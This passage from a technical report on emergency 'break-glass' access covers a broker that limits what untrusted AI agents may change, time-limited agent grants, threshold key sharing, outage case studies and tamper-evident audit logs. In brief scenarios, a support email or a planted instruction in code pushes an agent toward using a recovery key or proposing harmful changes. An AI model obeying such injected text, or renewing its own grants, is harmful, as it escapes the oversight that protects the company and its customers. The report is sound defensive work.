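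| Scope | The cloud platform or the broker can enforce every limit |

For the drift condition, the broker compares the relevant parts of the system at approval, E, with their state now, S, and requires that

distance(E, S) ≤ ε

where ε is the largest change that the company's policy allows. If the network in the example no longer exists, the broker refuses to open the port. If all the conditions hold, it obtains a temporary credential for that action, makes the change itself and signs a record of the result. It also signs a record of each refusal, with the reason.

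The revocation condition uses a single number for the whole company. Each certificate contains the number that was current when the admission service signed it. In an emergency, staff can cancel every outstanding certificate by raising the number. In tests, this took effect within 5.2 seconds. Raising the number doesn't withdraw credentials that the broker has already obtained, which last at least 15 minutes on AWS.

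### What the proof covers

He and Yu prove that, under their assumptions, an untrusted agent can't change a production system unless its request meets all eight conditions. They suppose that a forbidden change has happened and consider each way it could have happened. If the agent bypassed the broker, the cloud system must have accepted a change from somebody other than the broker, which the assumptions rule out. If the agent went through the broker with an invalid certificate, the broker must have skipped one of its checks, which the assumptions also rule out.

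The argument is sound but simple, and its assumptions are hard to meet. The company has to remove every permanent credential that lets an agent change production systems. Those systems must then reject changes from ordinary service accounts and engineers' laptops, which means rebuilding much of the company's access control. The broker, the signing keys, the log and the cloud provider's controls must all work correctly.

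The proof doesn't show that an approved change is safe. If the admission service approves a harmful firewall rule, the broker will apply it.

A prototype blocked all 1,000 attempts at each of nine kinds of simulated attack and failure. This is good evidence that the checks work as intended, but weaker evidence that they would stop attackers who look for something the designers forgot. The broker typically added 137 milliseconds to a change on AWS, which hardly matters for a firewall rule. With ε set to zero, it refused 4.2% of requests in a simulated workload because something in the target had changed, even if only a description. If the broker fails, agents can't make any changes.

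### An agent that may open pull requests for 15 minutes

The online shop could use a much simpler broker. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to correct the assistant's answers about late parcels. At 10:00 she gives the agent permission to open pull requests in the assistant's repository until 10:15. An automatic rule allows this because a person will review any change before it takes effect.

The agent edits a copy of the code in an isolated environment that has no GitHub token. The broker holds the token, which belongs to a service account with access to this repository only. When the agent finishes, it sends its changes to the broker. The broker confirms the agent's identity with the platform that runs it, then checks the time, repository, action and changed files. The agent might make these requests:

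| Time | Request | Broker's response |
|---|---|---|
| 10:06 | Open a pull request that changes the prompt about late parcels | Opens it |
| 10:08 | Open one that also changes the release workflow | Refuses, because the agent may not edit workflows |
| 10:09 | Merge its own pull request | Refuses, because the grant doesn't cover merging |
| 10:11 | Open a pull request in the payments repository | Refuses, because the grant covers one repository |
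| 10:16 | Open another pull request in the assistant's repository | Refuses, because the grant has expired |

The ban on editing workflows matters because a pull request starts with a new branch, and the attacker at Red Hat needed only the ability to create branches. The shop's broker can put the agent's branch in a separate copy of the repository. GitHub doesn't normally give identity tokens to pull requests from copies. The exception is the trigger that TanStack's size check used, so the shop should remove that trigger from any workflow that runs proposed code.

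The 15-minute limit works even if GitHub's token lasts longer, because the agent never receives that token. But the limit doesn't stop a malicious instruction in the code or a customer's message from leading the agent to propose a harmful change at 10:06. The broker can limit the damage by allowing only one or two pull requests per task, but the reviewer still has to read them. If the agent needs more time, the programmer should renew the grant herself, because an agent that can renew its own grants has standing access.

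### Keeping emergency credentials away from agents

An agent should not be able to use or even read an emergency credential. Agents can't reliably tell a real emergency from text that describes one. An attacker could send a support email saying that the database is failing and that the agent must use the recovery key. Using the key would set off the alarm, but the agent could delete the database before anybody responded.

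The proof by He and Yu depends on this separation, because an agent with an emergency credential could change a system without going through the broker. The rule has to cover indirect access too. For example, the shop's mailbox agent must not be able to read password-reset messages for the emergency account. An engineer should also avoid using the emergency credential on a laptop where an agent runs with her permissions, since the agent may be able to read it.

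An agent can still help in an emergency by alerting the person on call and preparing a repair for them to review. That person needs a way to get access when the broker is down. In a scheme proposed by He and Yu, staff sign an emergency request, which the broker checks and carries out. This works if the revocation service has failed, but not if the broker has.

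## Designing and using an emergency override

An override that runs through a JIT service fails when the service does, and the override that He and Yu propose likewise fails when its broker does. Staff then need an access route that depends on neither system. A company can build and test that route only while everything still works, so most of the work on a break-glass override comes before the emergency.

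### Before: triggers, holders, credentials and drills

A company should write down when staff may use the override, so that an engineer who has just woken up doesn't have to work out whether the situation is serious enough. The online shop might choose three triggers:

- The sign-in or approval service has been down for 15 minutes and customers can't place orders.
- Customer data is leaking and no approver has answered for ten minutes.
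- An attacker may control accounts that normally request or approve access.

A company can be locked out of its own systems without an attack or an outage. Microsoft describes a company in which every administrator is only eligible for the role, activation requires approval, and nobody has named an approver. The system then turns to administrators whose roles are already active, but there are none, so nobody can approve an activation request. A company can also lose access when a mobile network failure blocks second-factor codes, or when the last person with full administrator rights leaves.

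The company then names the people who may open the override (the holders) and writes their phone numbers on paper. It needs more than one holder in case one is unavailable. In October 2021, Crossref, which registers identifiers for scholarly publications, lost both its network connections while its only local infrastructure engineer was in surgery. A developer went to the data centre instead, but the entry procedure had changed since their last visit. Restoring the connection took almost two hours (Crossref, 2021).

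Microsoft recommends that a company have at least two emergency accounts that belong to no individual and don't rely on the company's own sign-in system. They should use a different sign-in method from the administrators' everyday accounts. For example, if administrators normally approve sign-ins on a phone, the emergency accounts should use hardware security keys. The company should keep these keys in fireproof safes in separate places. The keys and accounts must not expire or be removed by automatic clean-up.

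Emergency accounts also need an exemption from rules that could block a sign-in, such as a ban on unfamiliar devices. Microsoft suggests putting these accounts in a group and exempting the group. Anyone who can add an account to the group can then exempt it from the rules, so the company should set an alert for changes to the group's membership as well as for sign-ins.

Microsoft's advice on second factors is inconsistent. Its *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* recommends exempting at least one account from them and protecting it with a long random password. Other Microsoft guidance treats multi-factor sign-in as mandatory and recommends meeting the requirement with a hardware key or a certificate. A key or certificate is safer because a sign-in page that requires a second factor may reject a password alone.

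Before relying on the override, the company should list everything needed to use it: a phone, a laptop, a network connection, a working sign-in page and somebody who can open the safe. It should then check whether the failure that causes the emergency could also make any of these unavailable. For example, staff can't reach an emergency contact list stored in the company's chat system if that system is down. If the second factor is on a device, Microsoft says the device should have two network connections that won't fail together, such as office wireless and a mobile network.

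Drills reveal problems that this list misses. Microsoft recommends one at least every 90 days and after staff changes. Somebody signs in to the emergency account, performs an administrative task and confirms that the alert arrives. The team also checks that nobody has linked the account to a personal phone, and changes the safe's combination if someone who knew it has left. Some drills are worth holding at night, without warning the holders, to learn how many of them answer. The staff who monitor security alerts should know about every drill, or they may treat it as an attack.

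### During and after: use it briefly, then close it

One person declares the emergency, names the trigger and takes charge. That person opens the override with as many other holders as the company requires. The sign-in should automatically alert the remaining holders, but somebody should also phone one of them, since the failure may have taken down the alert system.

The people using the override should do only what the emergency requires. With full administrator rights, they may be tempted to fix other faults too, which adds risk and makes the later review harder. A second person should record each action as it happens, with the time and the reason. This record matters even if the systems keep an audit log, because the log may be unavailable or the attacker may have access to it.

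When the work is done, the holders sign out, end all open sessions and replace the emergency credential. They also restore every rule they relaxed. LiteLLM's temporary change to its release approvals made the October attack less conspicuous, which shows why an end date matters. Each rule should get an owner and a deadline when it is relaxed, and if possible the system should restore it automatically. Only someone who didn't relax the rule should be able to extend the deadline. The record then goes to people who took no part in the emergency.

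### A poisoned package in the AI gateway

Suppose the online shop's override has five holders. At home, each keeps a laptop used only for the override, an encrypted copy of the emergency credential and one share of its passphrase. Any two shares reveal the passphrase, so any two holders can open the override. One night, the on-call engineer, who is also a holder, receives a warning that a package in the shop's AI gateway steals credentials.

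| Minute | Action |
|---|---|
| 0 | The warning arrives and names the malicious version. |
| 3 | The engineer finds that version in the shop's inventory, without starting Python on the server. It is on the gateway, a build machine and a colleague's laptop. |
| 5 | She pauses the gateway and the build machine from the hosting company's control panel. The shop's assistant stops answering customers. |
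| 7 | She phones the colleague, who shuts down the laptop. |
| 9 | She declares an emergency, because the malware could read the tokens of people who approve access. She starts a written record. |
| 13 | Another holder answers the phone. They combine their shares, and she signs in to the emergency account on her emergency laptop. The alert reaches all five holders. |
| 15 | She revokes credentials that can create other credentials, such as the hosting company's administrator tokens and the GitHub owners' tokens. |
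| 19 | She revokes the mailbox tool's credential, which gives access to password-reset messages. |
| 22 | She revokes the keys for both model providers. |
| 25 | She revokes the database password and everything else that the three machines could reach. |
| 30 | The other holder looks for accounts, keys and workflow changes that the attacker may have added. |
| 55 | They check that the old provider keys no longer work, since deleted keys can stay valid for a while. |
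| 60 | They restore normal approvals for two colleagues with clean machines, then close the emergency account. |
| 120 | Staff start a rebuilt gateway with a clean version and new keys, using ordinary JIT access. |
| Next working day | The holders replace the emergency credential and its shares, and hand over the record. |

The engineer isolates the machines first because a paused program can't steal the replacement keys or react to a revoked token. Pausing a server also preserves its memory for investigators. If the hosting company can't pause a server, the engineer should cut the server's network connection from outside, copy its memory if that takes only a few minutes, and then stop it.

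Isolating the machines doesn't affect copies of the keys that are already elsewhere, so responders then have to revoke the keys within minutes. Two people can work faster by dividing the machines between them, as long as they confirm that each machine has stopped before anyone revokes the tokens stored on it.

They should revoke first if the logs show that the attacker is using a token, because every minute of delay adds to the damage. They should also revoke first if the colleague with the infected laptop doesn't answer. The shop might wait ten minutes for a reply before revoking an ordinary token, but much less for one that can publish software to customers. Losing the files on one laptop is better than sending malware to everyone who installs the shop's packages.

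The engineer didn't need the override to pause the gateway. Pausing a server is easy to reverse and leaves the shop with only some unanswered questions, so an automatic rule should let whoever is on call do it at any hour. At LiteLLM, by contrast, staff who knew about the malicious images on Docker Hub had to wake colleagues before anyone could remove the images. Revoking credentials across the whole company is much more disruptive, and a thief with that power could lock everyone out, so it makes sense to require two holders to use it.

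### Are permanent emergency accounts just standing access?

The emergency accounts that Bistolfi and colleagues describe can only request permissions, so someone who steals one still needs approval. Using an account alerts the security team, and any permissions granted expire automatically after a short, preset time.

The attackers who breached Microsoft used an old test account. The breach has been cited as an example of how permanently privileged emergency accounts often contribute to the incidents they are meant to solve. It is good evidence against forgotten permissions, but it isn't evidence about an emergency account when a company keeps the credentials in a safe, tests the account every quarter and monitors it for sign-ins.

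Microsoft gives the opposite advice. It tells customers to make the emergency account's administrator role permanently active, because activating an eligible role requires the JIT service. A company without such an account cannot recover if the approval chain breaks. However, a thief who gets the key and can unlock it has full control without needing approval.

Both sides describe real risks, so the useful question is what would have worked when companies actually lost access to their own systems.

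### Facebook, October 2021

On 4 October 2021 a routine maintenance command disconnected all of Facebook's data centres. According to Facebook (2021), the command was meant to measure the spare capacity of its backbone, the network that links the data centres. A tool that checks such commands failed to stop it because of a bug.

The disconnection also made Facebook's DNS servers unreachable, although they were still running. These servers translate names such as facebook.com into network addresses, and they stop announcing themselves to the internet when they can't reach a data centre. They all did so at once. Many of the internal tools that engineers use to investigate outages stopped working too.

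Facebook had a separate emergency network for reaching its equipment, but it had failed as well. Engineers had to travel to the data centres, where physical security delayed them. Facebook had also designed its routers and other hardware to be hard to modify, even with physical access. Richard (2022), in *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*, puts the whole outage at about six hours.

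An override that relied on a JIT service would almost certainly have failed, because requests and approvals need a network. A permanent administrator account wouldn't have helped much either, since engineers had no connection to use it over. They needed someone next to the equipment with permission to change it, and a way to grant that permission while the network was down.

Facebook argued that much stronger everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare event. That is reasonable, but Facebook could probably have avoided some of the delay, without weakening security, by having staff rehearse getting into its buildings. It regularly ran drills for losing a service, a data centre or a whole region, but had never simulated losing the backbone. The drills did help with the restart. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and switching everything on at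 once could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes.

### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare's outage on 18 November 2025 began with a change to database permissions. The change more than doubled the number of entries in a file that Cloudflare's software uses to detect bots, and the software failed when the file exceeded a fixed limit. Customers' sites began returning errors at 11:28 UTC, staff opened an incident call at 11:35, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30 (Prince, 2025, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*).

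The outage also affected Access, Cloudflare's product for controlling who can sign in to a company's internal tools. Most people who tried to sign in failed until staff bypassed part of the network at 13:05, but people who had signed in before the outage kept their access. Cloudflare uses its own security products internally, and its *Code Orange* (2025) reports that these products kept staff from the tools they needed, both in November and in a shorter outage on 5 December. Some internal systems also depended on each other, so one couldn't recover without another.

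Many customers couldn't sign in to change their own settings, because the login page relied on a Cloudflare service that checks whether a visitor is human. Customers with an open session or an API token could still get in, which is the best evidence in either case for keeping a permanent credential. But a permanent emergency account that had to use the same login page would have failed too.

A better override would have shortened the outage but not prevented it. Cloudflare does not estimate how much time it lost to access problems. Its staff also spent time wrongly suspecting an attack, partly because the company's status page, which ran on someone else's systems, happened to fail as well.

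A similar lockout had happened earlier that year. *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025* (Hartman and Desai, 2025) describes a storage failure that took down Access and parts of the customer dashboard for two hours and 28 minutes. The fault began in the storage beneath Workers KV, a data service on which many Cloudflare products rely. Workers KV failed again in November, for a different reason, and disrupted Access again. A company whose emergency procedure began with signing in through Access could therefore have been unable to use that procedure twice in about five months.

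Cloudflare has since built backup ways to authorise staff for 18 key services. Its earlier emergency routes were open to only a handful of people and gave access to few tools. On 7 April 2026 more than 200 employees practised using the new ones. The new routes avoid some of the dispute, because the company can still check each person without the usual sign-in system. But Cloudflare has published little about who approves the access or when it ends, and a route open to more people gives an attacker more accounts to target.

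The table compares the three arrangements. It assumes that the backup route has its own sign-in system but uses the company's network.

| Failure | JIT override | Sealed permanent account | Backup authorisation route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual approver is asleep | Works if other approvers answer | Works | Works if its own approvers answer |
| JIT service is down | Fails | Works | Works |
| Main sign-in page is down | Fails | Works only through another page | Works |
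| Company network is down | Fails | Fails for systems on that network | Fails |

Most companies need a JIT override and a sealed account. Staff should use the override, which expires automatically, when the JIT service is working but an approver is missing or a rule doesn't fit. They should open the sealed account only when the JIT service is down or an attacker may control it. The sealed account is still standing access, as Bistolfi and colleagues would point out. But malware on a laptop can't copy a hardware key kept in a safe, which rules out the most common way of stealing credentials in the attacks described earlier.

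Limiting the sealed account to repairing the sign-in system adds little protection, because anyone who can change the sign-in rules can usually give themselves access to everything else.

### How many of five holders must agree

If one holder can open the override alone, the company will rarely be locked out, but a thief needs to compromise only one person. Requiring more holders makes theft harder and lockouts more likely. With five holders, each of whom answers with probability p, the chance that at least k answer is

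P(at least k) = Σ C(5, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)⁵⁻ⁱ, added up for i from k to 5

where C(5, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from five. Suppose each holder is reachable in an emergency with probability 0.7. Suppose also that an attacker has compromised each holder with probability 0.02. The same formula then gives the attacker's chance of success, with 0.02 in place of 0.7.

| Holders who must agree | Access succeeds | Attacker succeeds if breaches are independent | Attacker succeeds if half the risk is shared |
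|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 9.6% | 5.9% |
| 2 | 96.9% | 0.38% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 83.7% | 0.008% | 1.0% |

Requiring three holders instead of two makes an attacker about 50 times less likely to succeed, if breaches are independent. It also raises the share of emergencies that end in a lockout from one in 32 to about one in six.

But a single poisoned package may compromise all the holders at once. In the last column, each holder still has a 2% chance of being compromised, but half of that comes from one event that hits all five. If three holders are required, the attacker's chance of success is then about 1%, roughly 130 times what it would be if breaches were independent. Requiring the third holder lowers that chance by only a tenth of a percentage point and still reduces availability by 13 points.

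The reachability figure also depends on the holders being independent. If all five holders live in one city and each answers with probability 0.4 at four in the morning, the company gets access 92% of the time if it requires one holder, 66% if it requires two and 32% if it requires three. For most small companies, requiring two of five is sensible, provided that the holders don't all sleep at the same time. With that rule in place, the company gains more by separating the holders than by requiring a third signature. It can choose people in different time zones and on different teams, and keep their shares of the credential off their everyday computers.

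The company also has to enforce the rule without relying on an approval service, which may be down. It can do this by splitting the passphrase among the holders. The company treats the passphrase as a number, draws a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at that number, and gives each holder one point on the line. Any two points determine the line and therefore the passphrase, but a single point reveals nothing, because a line through it could cross the axis anywhere. (Real systems use arithmetic on a finite set of numbers, which makes this exactly true.) To require three holders, the company uses a parabola instead.

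When two holders combine their shares, at least one of them learns the passphrase and could later open the override alone. This is another reason to replace the credential after every use, including drills.

A hardware key can't be split like this, but a safe with two combinations is a rough substitute. If three holders know one combination and two know the other, opening the safe takes one person from each group. The chance of getting access is then (1 − 0.3³) × (1 − 0.3²), or 88.5%, compared with 96.9% for any two of five. Someone also has to travel to the safe, so this suits an office with staff on site better than the online shop.

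### What standards and law require

*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), from the US standards agency NIST, is a catalogue of security measures that US federal agencies use and many companies have adopted in part. One of its controls, AC-3(10), calls for an audited override of automated access rules. According to myctrl.tools' *Audited Override Of Access Control Mechanisms*, which reproduces the control, the organisation has to specify the conditions for an override and the roles that may use it. The example conditions are a threat to human life and an event that threatens critical missions or business functions. A company that has written down its override triggers and named who holds override access has already done most of this.

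Another control, AC-2(2), requires systems to remove or disable temporary and emergency accounts automatically after a set period, according to STIGViewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*. It applies to systems for which NIST considers the consequences of a breach moderate or high. NIST uses "emergency account" to mean an account that somebody activates quickly in response to a crisis. The discussion of the main account control, which STIGViewer also reproduces, distinguishes these from "accounts of last resort", which people use when, for example, the network is unavailable. Accounts of last resort stay available, and the automatic deadline doesn't apply to them.

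A sealed account of the kind Microsoft recommends fits the description of an account of last resort. The company should label it that way in its records, because an auditor or a clean-up program might otherwise treat it as an emergency account and disable it. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-2 Mappings* includes NIST's advice that organisations may want to prohibit emergency and shared accounts altogether because of the added risk.

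American health-privacy law is shorter and less flexible. It covers health care organisations and the businesses that handle patient data for them, which can include an AI company that processes a hospital's records. eCFR's *Technical safeguards*, the government's continuously updated text, labels an emergency access procedure "Required", so an organisation can't refuse all emergency access on security grounds. govinfo's *Technical safeguards*, from the 2019 edition, requires procedures for "obtaining necessary electronic protected health information during an emergency". The clause doesn't specify how many people must agree or whether the account may be permanent, but the word "necessary" suggests that the procedure shouldn't open every record.

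### Overriding a single rule

Some overrides don't need an all-powerful account. Google's Binary Authorization checks container images before they run and blocks any that break a company's policy, such as images without an approved signature. Suppose the shop has patched a serious flaw in its gateway, but the service that signs images is down. The shop needs to run one unsigned image and has no reason to give anyone full control of its systems.

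Google Cloud's *Use breakglass (GKE, Distributed Cloud)* describes the override for Kubernetes, a system for running containers. An engineer adds a break-glass label to the file that describes the program and deploys it again. The image then runs even if the policy forbids it. Google's audit log automatically records the override, even if the policy would have allowed the image anyway, so the log also shows unnecessary uses. Google's instructions don't include a second person's approval, and a thief who can deploy programs may also be able to add the label, so a company using the override needs an automatic alert from the log.

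Afterwards, the engineer has to remove the label from the file, or the next deployment that uses the file will skip the check too. Older files may use a different marker that Google no longer recommends but still accepts. An alert based on the log catches both markers, whereas searching the company's files for the new label would miss the older one.

Cloud Run, Google's simpler service for running containers, has a break-glass button that prompts for a written justification and logs it. Google Cloud's *Use breakglass (Cloud Run)* warns against adding the override directly to the service's settings file, because all later deployments may then skip the check and log the same justification. If the override was meant for one urgent patch, anyone who reads only the logged justifications may think that every later deployment was part of the same emergency. After using the override, the shop should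 try to deploy a harmless image that the policy ought to block, and confirm that the service rejects it.

### Limiting what an emergency opens

Muslim and Grégoire (2026), in *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework*, propose a break-glass system that opens only the relevant part of a patient's record. Medical devices first measure signs such as heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen. Fixed rules turn these measurements into one or more emergency states, such as a stroke or cardiac arrest. A table prepared in advance links each state to labels on the patient's past episodes of care. If S is the set of emergency states that the measurements indicate, the system permits the labels

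L = { l : the table links l to at least one state in S }

and releases only episodes that carry at least one label in L. A separate authority checks the request and signs a token that names the doctor, the patient, the permitted labels and a time limit. The patient's usual consent settings play no part, so an old refusal can't block urgent care.

The researchers simulated six emergencies with synthetic records. When the record had 500 items, the system withheld between 78% (for trauma) and 93% (for low blood sugar) of them. With 1,000 items, it withheld between 85.4% and 95.5%. The share withheld rose because the number of relevant items grew more slowly than the record did. For trauma, that number rose from 110 to 145 when the record doubled. A real patient's record might grow differently.

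These results show how much the system hides, but not whether it hides something a doctor needs. Suppose a patient arrives after a car crash, and the only mention of a penicillin allergy is in an episode labelled "anaphylaxis". If the table doesn't link trauma to that label, the doctor won't see the allergy. Whoever prepares the table can fix this case by always releasing allergies, but would have to anticipate every similar case. A hospital would probably want another override for the rest of the record, with a louder alarm. The design also depends on working devices, a way to identify the patient from biometric data, and an outside authority that can sign the token, so it could fail in the kind of outage that locked out Facebook's engineers.

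A company that runs AI systems could use the same idea by preparing a separate emergency role for each kind of emergency:

| Declared emergency | What the role permits | What stays closed |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | Pause servers, revoke credentials, read sign-in logs | Customers' messages, model weights |
| Damaged order database | Restore a backup, read the order tables | Mailboxes, release process |
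| Malicious release | Withdraw packages and images, stop the build pipeline | Customer data, publishing new versions |

This limits mistakes and curiosity, and makes it easier to notice an action that doesn't fit the emergency. It is weaker against a thief, who would declare whichever emergency opened the most useful systems. Muslim and Grégoire's system chooses the scope from measurements that the devices have authenticated, but here the scope depends on an engineer's statement of what has happened. The company could require evidence from its monitoring tools, but then the override would depend on those tools. It is simpler to ask the second holder to confirm that the emergency is real before agreeing.

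## Auditing overrides and catching their abuse

The second holder may be half asleep or may trust a colleague who is lying, so somebody has to check afterwards what people did with the override, mainly by using the audit log. But an override often gives full administrator rights, which may include the right to change the log, so the company has to protect the log before relying on it.

### Five forms of abuse and their traces

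The log alone is rarely enough to reveal abuse. A reviewer usually has to compare it with something else.

| Form of abuse | Trace | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity or theft by an insider | Someone opened data unrelated to the emergency | The stated reason |
| Invented emergency | An override with no fault before it | Monitoring data and customers' complaints |
| Stolen emergency credential | A sign-in that no holder recognises | Each holder's answer by phone |
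| Temporary exception that never ends | A relaxed rule still in force | Approved settings and end dates |
| Routine use to avoid a slow process | The same people and reasons, often in office hours | Waiting times for ordinary requests |

An insider can abuse access granted during a real emergency. An engineer repairing the order database, for example, could also look up a former partner's purchases. Some hospitals check for this kind of snooping automatically. UNC Health's *Auditing Access to Electronic Medical Record* describes software that combines staff records with access logs to find employees who looked up co-workers, relatives, neighbours or prominent patients.

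A careful abuser may cause a real fault, for example by stopping a service, to create an emergency that justifies the override. The reviewer should also check who changed what shortly before the fault. Muslim and Grégoire require evidence of the emergency in the form of patient measurements. Requiring evidence gives less protection here, because an engineer who can cause a fault can usually produce the evidence too.

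An exception that never ends may add nothing to the log after its first day, so someone has to look for it in the current settings. Routine use of overrides leaves many log entries, but each looks harmless on its own, so someone has to count them to notice the problem.

### A log that override holders can't quietly change

The LiteLLM attacker deleted the records of the release runs and apparently tried to avoid conspicuous log entries. To guard against such deletions, the company can send each entry immediately to a second system that override holders don't control. This system needs its own administrators, and the credential for sending entries should not permit changing or deleting them. An attacker can still stop the first system from sending entries, so it should also send a short message every minute, and the second system should raise an alarm if the messages stop.

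A hash chain makes changes to the log detectable. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so that

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

where H is the function that calculates the hash, hₙ is the hash of entry n, and hₙ₋₁ is the hash of the previous entry. Suppose Anna, one of the shop's holders, opens the emergency account and copies the customer list. The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

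| Entry | Action | Previous hash | This entry's hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anna opens the emergency account | 0000 | a41f |
| 2 | Anna copies the customer list | a41f | 7c02 |
| 3 | Anna closes the emergency account | 7c02 | e95b |

Anna now changes entry 2 to "Anna restarts the database". The hash of the altered entry is 3d88, but entry 3 still contains the old hash, 7c02, so anyone who recalculates the hashes will find the change. Anna can hide the change by putting 3d88 into entry 3 and recalculating that entry's hash. The chain then ends in 51ce and is consistent again. Only someone who kept the original last hash, e95b, can tell that she rewrote the log.

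Deleting the newest entries is even easier. If Anna removes entries 2 and 3, entry 1 is still a valid chain by itself, and nothing in it shows that other entries followed. But an outside party who holds e95b, such as an auditor, another company or a colleague with no access to the log, will notice that the log no longer contains an entry with that hash.

If the company sends out the latest hash once an hour, Anna can delete up to an hour of entries without anyone noticing, so during an override it should send the hash after every entry. The outside hash reveals a deletion but can't restore what Anna deleted, so the company also needs the full copy on the second system.

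Neither protection makes the entries true. If a thief signs in with Anna's credential, the log will name Anna.

Auditors may also make mistakes or have something to hide. *VAMS* (2018) describes a system for logging requests for communications data and medical records. Auditors can verify that nobody has altered the log, and others can verify the statistics the auditors publish. A company could use the same idea to let a customer or regulator check the number of overrides it reports, as long as its systems logged every override.

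### What to record, and what to keep out

A useful log entry identifies the person, the machine, the time, the action, the data or system affected, and the result. The log should also record the stated reason for the override, who approved it, and when it ended. It should cover refused attempts, and reads as well as changes. For a large export, the number of records is usually enough, and copying their contents into the log would create another leak.

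*Fact sheet 14*, guidance for Norwegian health care, calls for records that identify the actual person who had access. This is harder with a shared emergency account because the sign-in identifies only the account. Giving each holder a separate hardware key helps because the sign-in record can then identify the key.

Logs can leak secrets even when nobody attacks them. In March 2026, LiteLLM reported that its gateway could log API keys in plain text. This could happen with guardrails, which customers can add to check what goes to a model and what comes back, if a guardrail returned the complete request. Administrators could then read the request's key in the spending logs, and anyone with access to the customer's monitoring system could read it in the traces, the detailed records of each request.

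The gateway should remove secrets before it writes a log entry. Once a secret is in a log that nobody can change, the company can't easily delete it and has to rotate the key. If investigators need to know which key somebody used, the log can contain a hash of it. This is safe for a long random key, but a thief could guess a short password and check it against the hash.

The code that removes secrets can fail. In August 2026, LiteLLM applied its masking code to a record of failed requests, and a bug made the record roughly double with every retry. In September, one customer's gateways ran out of memory when a model provider kept failing and a supporting database was unreachable. Systems often fail together in an emergency, so a company should test its logging under those conditions too.

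### Overrides that became routine in Norway

Hospitals have long studied overrides. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) analysed access logs from a Norwegian hospital where staff could use exceptions to open records that the normal rules withheld. Staff used them so often and so widely that Rostad and Edsberg no longer considered them exceptions. The log was too large to audit for misuse, and many of the reasons recorded for using the exceptions were ready-made or uninformative. The informative ones still showed which needs the ordinary rules should cover.

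Norway's health inspectorate, Helsetilsynet, examined two large hospital trusts in the same year. Its *Elektronisk pasientjournal og taushetsplikt* reports that neither trust protected its patient records properly, and that staff who snooped ran little risk of being caught. System design was part of the problem, but the trusts also weren't fully using the controls they had.

The Norwegian hospitals therefore had an override that was easy to use and little effective review of its use. These studies don't show how much of the access was improper, and nobody could use a log like that to identify the people who were snooping.

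### A warning before access in Porto

Hospital S. João in Porto introduced an override for a much smaller set of records, reports containing genetic information. Portuguese law restricts access to these reports, and the hospital authorised 11 doctors to read them. Any other doctor saw a warning and could turn back or give a reason and continue. The system recorded both choices and emailed a weekly summary to the doctor's superior.

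Farinha, Cruz-Correia and colleagues, in *From Legislation to Practice* (2010), analysed the first 15 weeks. Doctors outside the authorised group tried to open a report 385 times. They turned back at the warning 177 times (46%) and used the override 208 times. In half of the overrides, the doctor gave urgency as the reason without saying what was urgent. In another 18%, the doctor claimed to belong in the authorised group, which may mean that the group was too small.

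The warning probably stopped some casual access. But some doctors may have mistaken it for a software error and tried several times, which would inflate the number of attempts. The comparison with the previous year is also weak evidence. The share of reports that unauthorised doctors tried to open fell from 17% to 11%, but the number of reports had tripled, and the later figure includes attempts that ended at the warning.

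The 208 overrides averaged about 14 a week, few enough for a hospital to review each one. Farinha and colleagues left a close study of the justifications for future work, so the number of proper overrides is unknown.

### Explaining accesses automatically in Michigan

When an access log is large, a program can look for a legitimate reason for each access and leave only the unexplained ones for people to review. Fabbri and LeFevre tested this in *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011) on a week of access logs from the University of Michigan Health System, during which about 12,000 users accessed 124,000 patients' records 4.5 million times.

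Their program searches the hospital's other data for a connection between the patient and the user. If Alice had an appointment with Dr Dave, that explains why he opened her record. If a nurse works with Dr Dave, the same appointment can explain the nurse's access. The hospital had no complete list of who worked together, so the researchers inferred working groups from which users opened the same patients' records.

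The program explained more than 94% of accesses. Most accesses were by users who had opened the same record before, and the program counted this as an explanation. Appointments, visits and documents involving the user explained only 11% of first accesses to a record. After the researchers added laboratory, medication and radiology data, working groups and patterns that the program had found itself, it explained 73% of first accesses on the last day of the week.

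The researchers measured false explanations using fake accesses that paired users and patients at random. This is an easy test because real snoopers choose people they know. For example, if a nurse looks up a colleague treated on the same ward, the data might contain an explanation for the access.

Even with 94% of accesses explained, about 270,000 a week would remain unexplained. The later paper *Explaining accesses to electronic medical records using diagnosis information* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2012) added patients' diagnoses as another source of explanations, so that compliance officers would have fewer accesses to review.

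### An email after the first offence

*Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) reports a trial involving 444 employees of a large medical centre whose monitoring system had caught them opening records without permission. That same night, 219 of them received an email saying that the system had identified the access and that it was a privacy violation, while the other 225 received no email. Over the seven-month trial, 4 of the warned employees (2%) opened records without permission again, compared with 90 of the others (40%).

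This is a large effect for one email, and the medical centre disciplined nobody until the trial ended. However, Culbertson worked for Protenus, which sells such monitoring. The paper describes the choice of employees as random but calls the trial nonrandomised, so it is unclear how comparable the groups were. Some warned employees may have asked a colleague to look instead, which this trial would not have detected.

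The trial also shows a weakness in automatic explanations. Of the 326 repeat violations by employees who received no warning, 313 involved the same patient as the employee's first violation. A program that accepts an earlier access as an explanation would have approved nearly all of them, so an earlier access should count only if it had a good explanation itself.

### What carries over to AI infrastructure

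Engineers, like doctors, will probably use an override routinely if the normal rules don't fit their work. They will also choose "urgent" from a list of reasons if that is the quickest way to get access. An AI company can avoid the second problem by asking for the incident number and a sentence on what the engineer intends to do.

Automatic explanations should work for engineers too. An on-call shift can explain why an engineer signed in to a server at night, and a customer's complaint can explain why an engineer read that customer's payments. But engineers can open tickets themselves, so the program should give those tickets less weight than a complaint from the customer or an alarm from a separate monitoring system.

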